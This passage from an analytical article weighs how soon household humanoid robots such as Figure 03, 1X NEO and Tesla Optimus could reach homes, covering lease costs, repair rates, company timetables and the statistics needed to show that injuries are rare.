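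Adcock has mentioned a lease of $300 to $500 a month. At the test's success rates, a family that used the robot for three chores a day would pay about $6 to $10 for each chore it finished. If the robot failed only once a month, they would pay between $3 and $6. A cleaner who charges $40 an hour, and who could also clean the bathroom, would work more than 12 hours a month for $500.

Koetsier reports that Figure 03 costs 90% less than its predecessor, but without the predecessor's cost it is hard to tell whether the lease would be profitable. If each robot cost $20,000 to build, Figure would need 40 monthly payments of $500, or 67 of $300, to recover that cost before paying for any repairs. Humanoid hardware is no longer extraordinarily expensive, however. The Chinese company Unitree lists its H2 humanoid at $29,900, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of robotics news from The Rundown.

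Repairs could be expensive because a humanoid has so many moving parts. Suppose a robot has 40 motors and each lasts 20,000 working hours on average. One of them would fail about every 500 hours. That is 100 days if the robot works five hours a day, or nearly three years if it does only half an hour of chores a day. Koetsier reports that Figure's next hand design has more motors than some entire robots. The extra motors may make the hand more dexterous but also more likely to break.

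A lease would leave Figure responsible for the robot's value and probably for its repairs. That would suit households, since few would want to ship a 61 kg machine back for repair. It would also give Figure a strong reason to make the robot last, because frequent technician visits could easily use up a monthly payment of $300.

### Figure's timetable

In February 2025, Adcock announced that Figure would begin "alpha testing" its robots in homes later that year. Alpha testing usually means early trials of an unfinished product. Figure's most substantial published results from homes came from the 30 California rentals, about 19 months after the announcement. Those trials were a research test and did not show what happens when a family lives with the robot.

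At a company meeting that Koetsier reported on in early November 2026, Adcock called Figure 04 "the iPhone 1 version of humanoids". He also described Figure's newest model as "baby AGI", meaning an early form of general intelligence for robots. Figure had more than $2 billion in cash. Koetsier's summary of the meeting includes no date for household sales and no success rate for the new model.

Adcock was more specific in a podcast published on 16 November. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he hoped that a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months", or by about May 2027, but stressed that he could not promise it. He also said that Figure would start selling to consumers only after it had proven that the robot was safe and reliable, and that customers would probably lease it.

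May 2027 is therefore a target for what the robot can do, not for when people can have one. It is still ambitious. Several hours of work could easily include 20 chores, and a robot with a 98.9% chance of finishing each one would finish all 20 only about 80% of the time. If "any home" includes cramped homes with stairs and pets, the robot would also have to handle much more variety than in September's test.

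Adcock said Figure's factory could make about 40,000 robots a year at full capacity. Manufacturing is therefore unlikely to delay the first few thousand home deliveries.

### Household robots on sale in late 2026

1X's NEO is closer to reaching private homes than Figure 03. 1X offers the robot to early buyers for $20,000, with priority delivery in 2026. It also plans a subscription at $499 a month, which would add up to about the purchase price after 40 months. The company has started production in Hayward, California, and plans to deliver the first robots to customers by the end of the year, according to heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

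NEO's abilities without human help are modest. According to The Robot Report, it should open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off lights from the first day. On its product page, 1X promises "basic autonomy" that will grow over time. For a complex chore that NEO doesn't know, such as laundry, owners can schedule a session in which a 1X employee supervises it remotely. The employee helps finish the chore, and the robot collects data it can learn from.

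Accounts differ on how much human operators control NEO. In October 2026, the Russian magazine Компьютерра described the robot as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. According to eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*, operators will partly control the first robots. NEO's product page gives only examples, not the share of chores that the robot finishes without an operator, which would be more useful to a buyer.

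Remote operators solve part of the reliability problem. When the software is stuck, a person can free the duvet or find the last toy, so the chore still gets done. But the customer has to let a stranger look around the home. At $20 an hour, half an hour of an operator's time each day would cost about $300 a month, more than half of the $499 subscription. 1X can afford this for early customers, but it can't make money on a large number of subscriptions unless NEO needs help much less often.

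NEO's hardware suits a home in several ways. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that it has a soft body, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge. Its newer hands can sense touch, control their force and withstand water. But Vargas (2026) cautions in *Home robots can already walk* that good hands do not make up for a lack of reliable autonomy.

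Other companies are further from delivery:

| Robot | Price | Planned delivery | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | By the end of 2026 | Reliable autonomy |
| Tesla Optimus | Perhaps $20,000 | Late 2027 | Better hands, durability and AI |
| Tuesday Labs Voxel | About $20,000 | 2028 or later | A major hardware redesign |
| Figure's home robot | Perhaps $300 to $500 a month | No date | Proof of safety and reliability |

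Musk moved the target for delivering Optimus to customers to late 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). A New York start-up is already taking refundable $200 deposits for Voxel, a $20,000 robot. *Media Monitor* reports that Voxel should tidy rooms, water plants and tell owners where it last saw their keys. Customers who put down such a small deposit are curious about the robot but may not pay the remaining $19,800.

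1X puts an unfinished robot into customers' homes and has operators handle the tasks it can't do. Figure tests without operators and intends to wait until its robot is reliable before selling it to households. Figure's approach avoids having strangers watch customers, but 1X may learn sooner about the things that happen only when a family is at home.

### The case for rapid progress

Figure went from a kitchen it had trained in to 30 unfamiliar homes within a year, which is a reason for optimism. Its supply of data is also growing. Koetsier reports that by November, 210,000 people a week were uploading a total of 81 minutes of video per second, more than twice September's rate. The rise from 8% to 56% is weaker evidence of fast progress than it looks, because it compares two ways of training a policy rather than two dates.

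The most persuasive part of their case is that robots can share what they learn. If one robot found a good way to handle an awkward fitted sheet, Figure could add the recording to its training data and send the improved network to every robot, whereas human cleaners don't automatically learn from each other. A fleet of 40,000 robots doing three chores a day would attempt 120,000 chores daily, about 286 times as many as Helix 2.5 attempted in the 30-home test. A problem that occurs once in 1,000 chores would turn up about 120 times a day.

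Failures in a particular home may also have only a few causes. If the robot fails every morning because the bed is too close to the wall, solving that problem prevents seven failures a week. An owner or technician might do this with a few demonstrations, as Nvidia did with GR00T 2.

A household robot can sell even if it makes mistakes. People buy robot vacuums that get stuck under furniture, because the failure is harmless and the owner can fix it in seconds. A humanoid that usually tidies the living room but sometimes leaves a toy behind could also be worth having, if its mistakes are equally harmless.

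Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to robot makers, claimed in January 2026 that humanoids would match human ability that year. Morgan Stanley projects nearly a billion of them by 2050. Both forecasts come from an earlier *Media Monitor* summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Helix 2.5's 44% failure rate at three simple chores in September suggests that Huang's date was too early, at least for housework.

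### Why rare failures could take years

Sceptics argue that getting from 56% to 90% may be much easier than getting from 99% to 99.9%. Engineers fix common failures first, and can collect plenty of examples of them. The remaining problems are numerous but individually rare, and each may need its own data. A problem that arises once in 1,000 chores had about a two-in-three chance of not appearing in any of Helix 2.5's 420 trials. A family that asked for three chores a day would encounter it about once a year.

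Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. Google began its project in 2009, and its cars were soon driving long distances on public roads with a safety driver. Its successor, Waymo, did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. The comparison is imperfect because most household accidents happen at low speed and a robot can often pause without blocking traffic. But a household robot also has to work without the lanes, signs and rules that guide cars.

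Some researchers doubt that more data will be enough. Jonathan Hurst of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics calls that premise fundamentally flawed, *Media Monitor* reports. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that methods that succeeded with language don't work for robotics, and said in January that no humanoid company knew how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. Helix 2.5's results are some evidence against the strongest version of this view, since training on human video helped it finish useful work in unfamiliar homes. They don't show that the same method can remove the last few per cent of failures.

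Weak sales to businesses are another reason for caution. Agility has one of the longest commercial records in the field, but it earned only $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots in that time, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). It does have a $300 million order for 1,000 robots from a related party. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that customers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids last year, but that only a few thousand are actually working and most of the others were bought for entertainment. Warehouses are simpler than homes and have staff who can restart a stuck robot, so humanoids will probably become common there first.

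Serious injuries would be the hardest failures to rule out. Suppose buyers would accept one serious injury per 1,000 households a year, which is probably too many. At three chores a day per household, that is one injury in about 1.1 million chores. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, Figure would need about 3.3 million chores without a serious injury. Completing that many would take 100 years in 30 homes, three years with Figure's first 1,000 robots, and less than a month with 40,000 robots.

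Figure therefore needs a large fleet to prove that its robots are safe, but families have good reason to want that proof before they let one into their home. Figure could start with customers who have no children or pets, limit the robot's speed, or let it work only when nobody is home. Working in empty homes would greatly reduce the risk of injury while Figure collected other evidence, but Figure would learn little about what the robot does when a toddler walks up behind it. Families with small children would probably have to wait longest for a robot.
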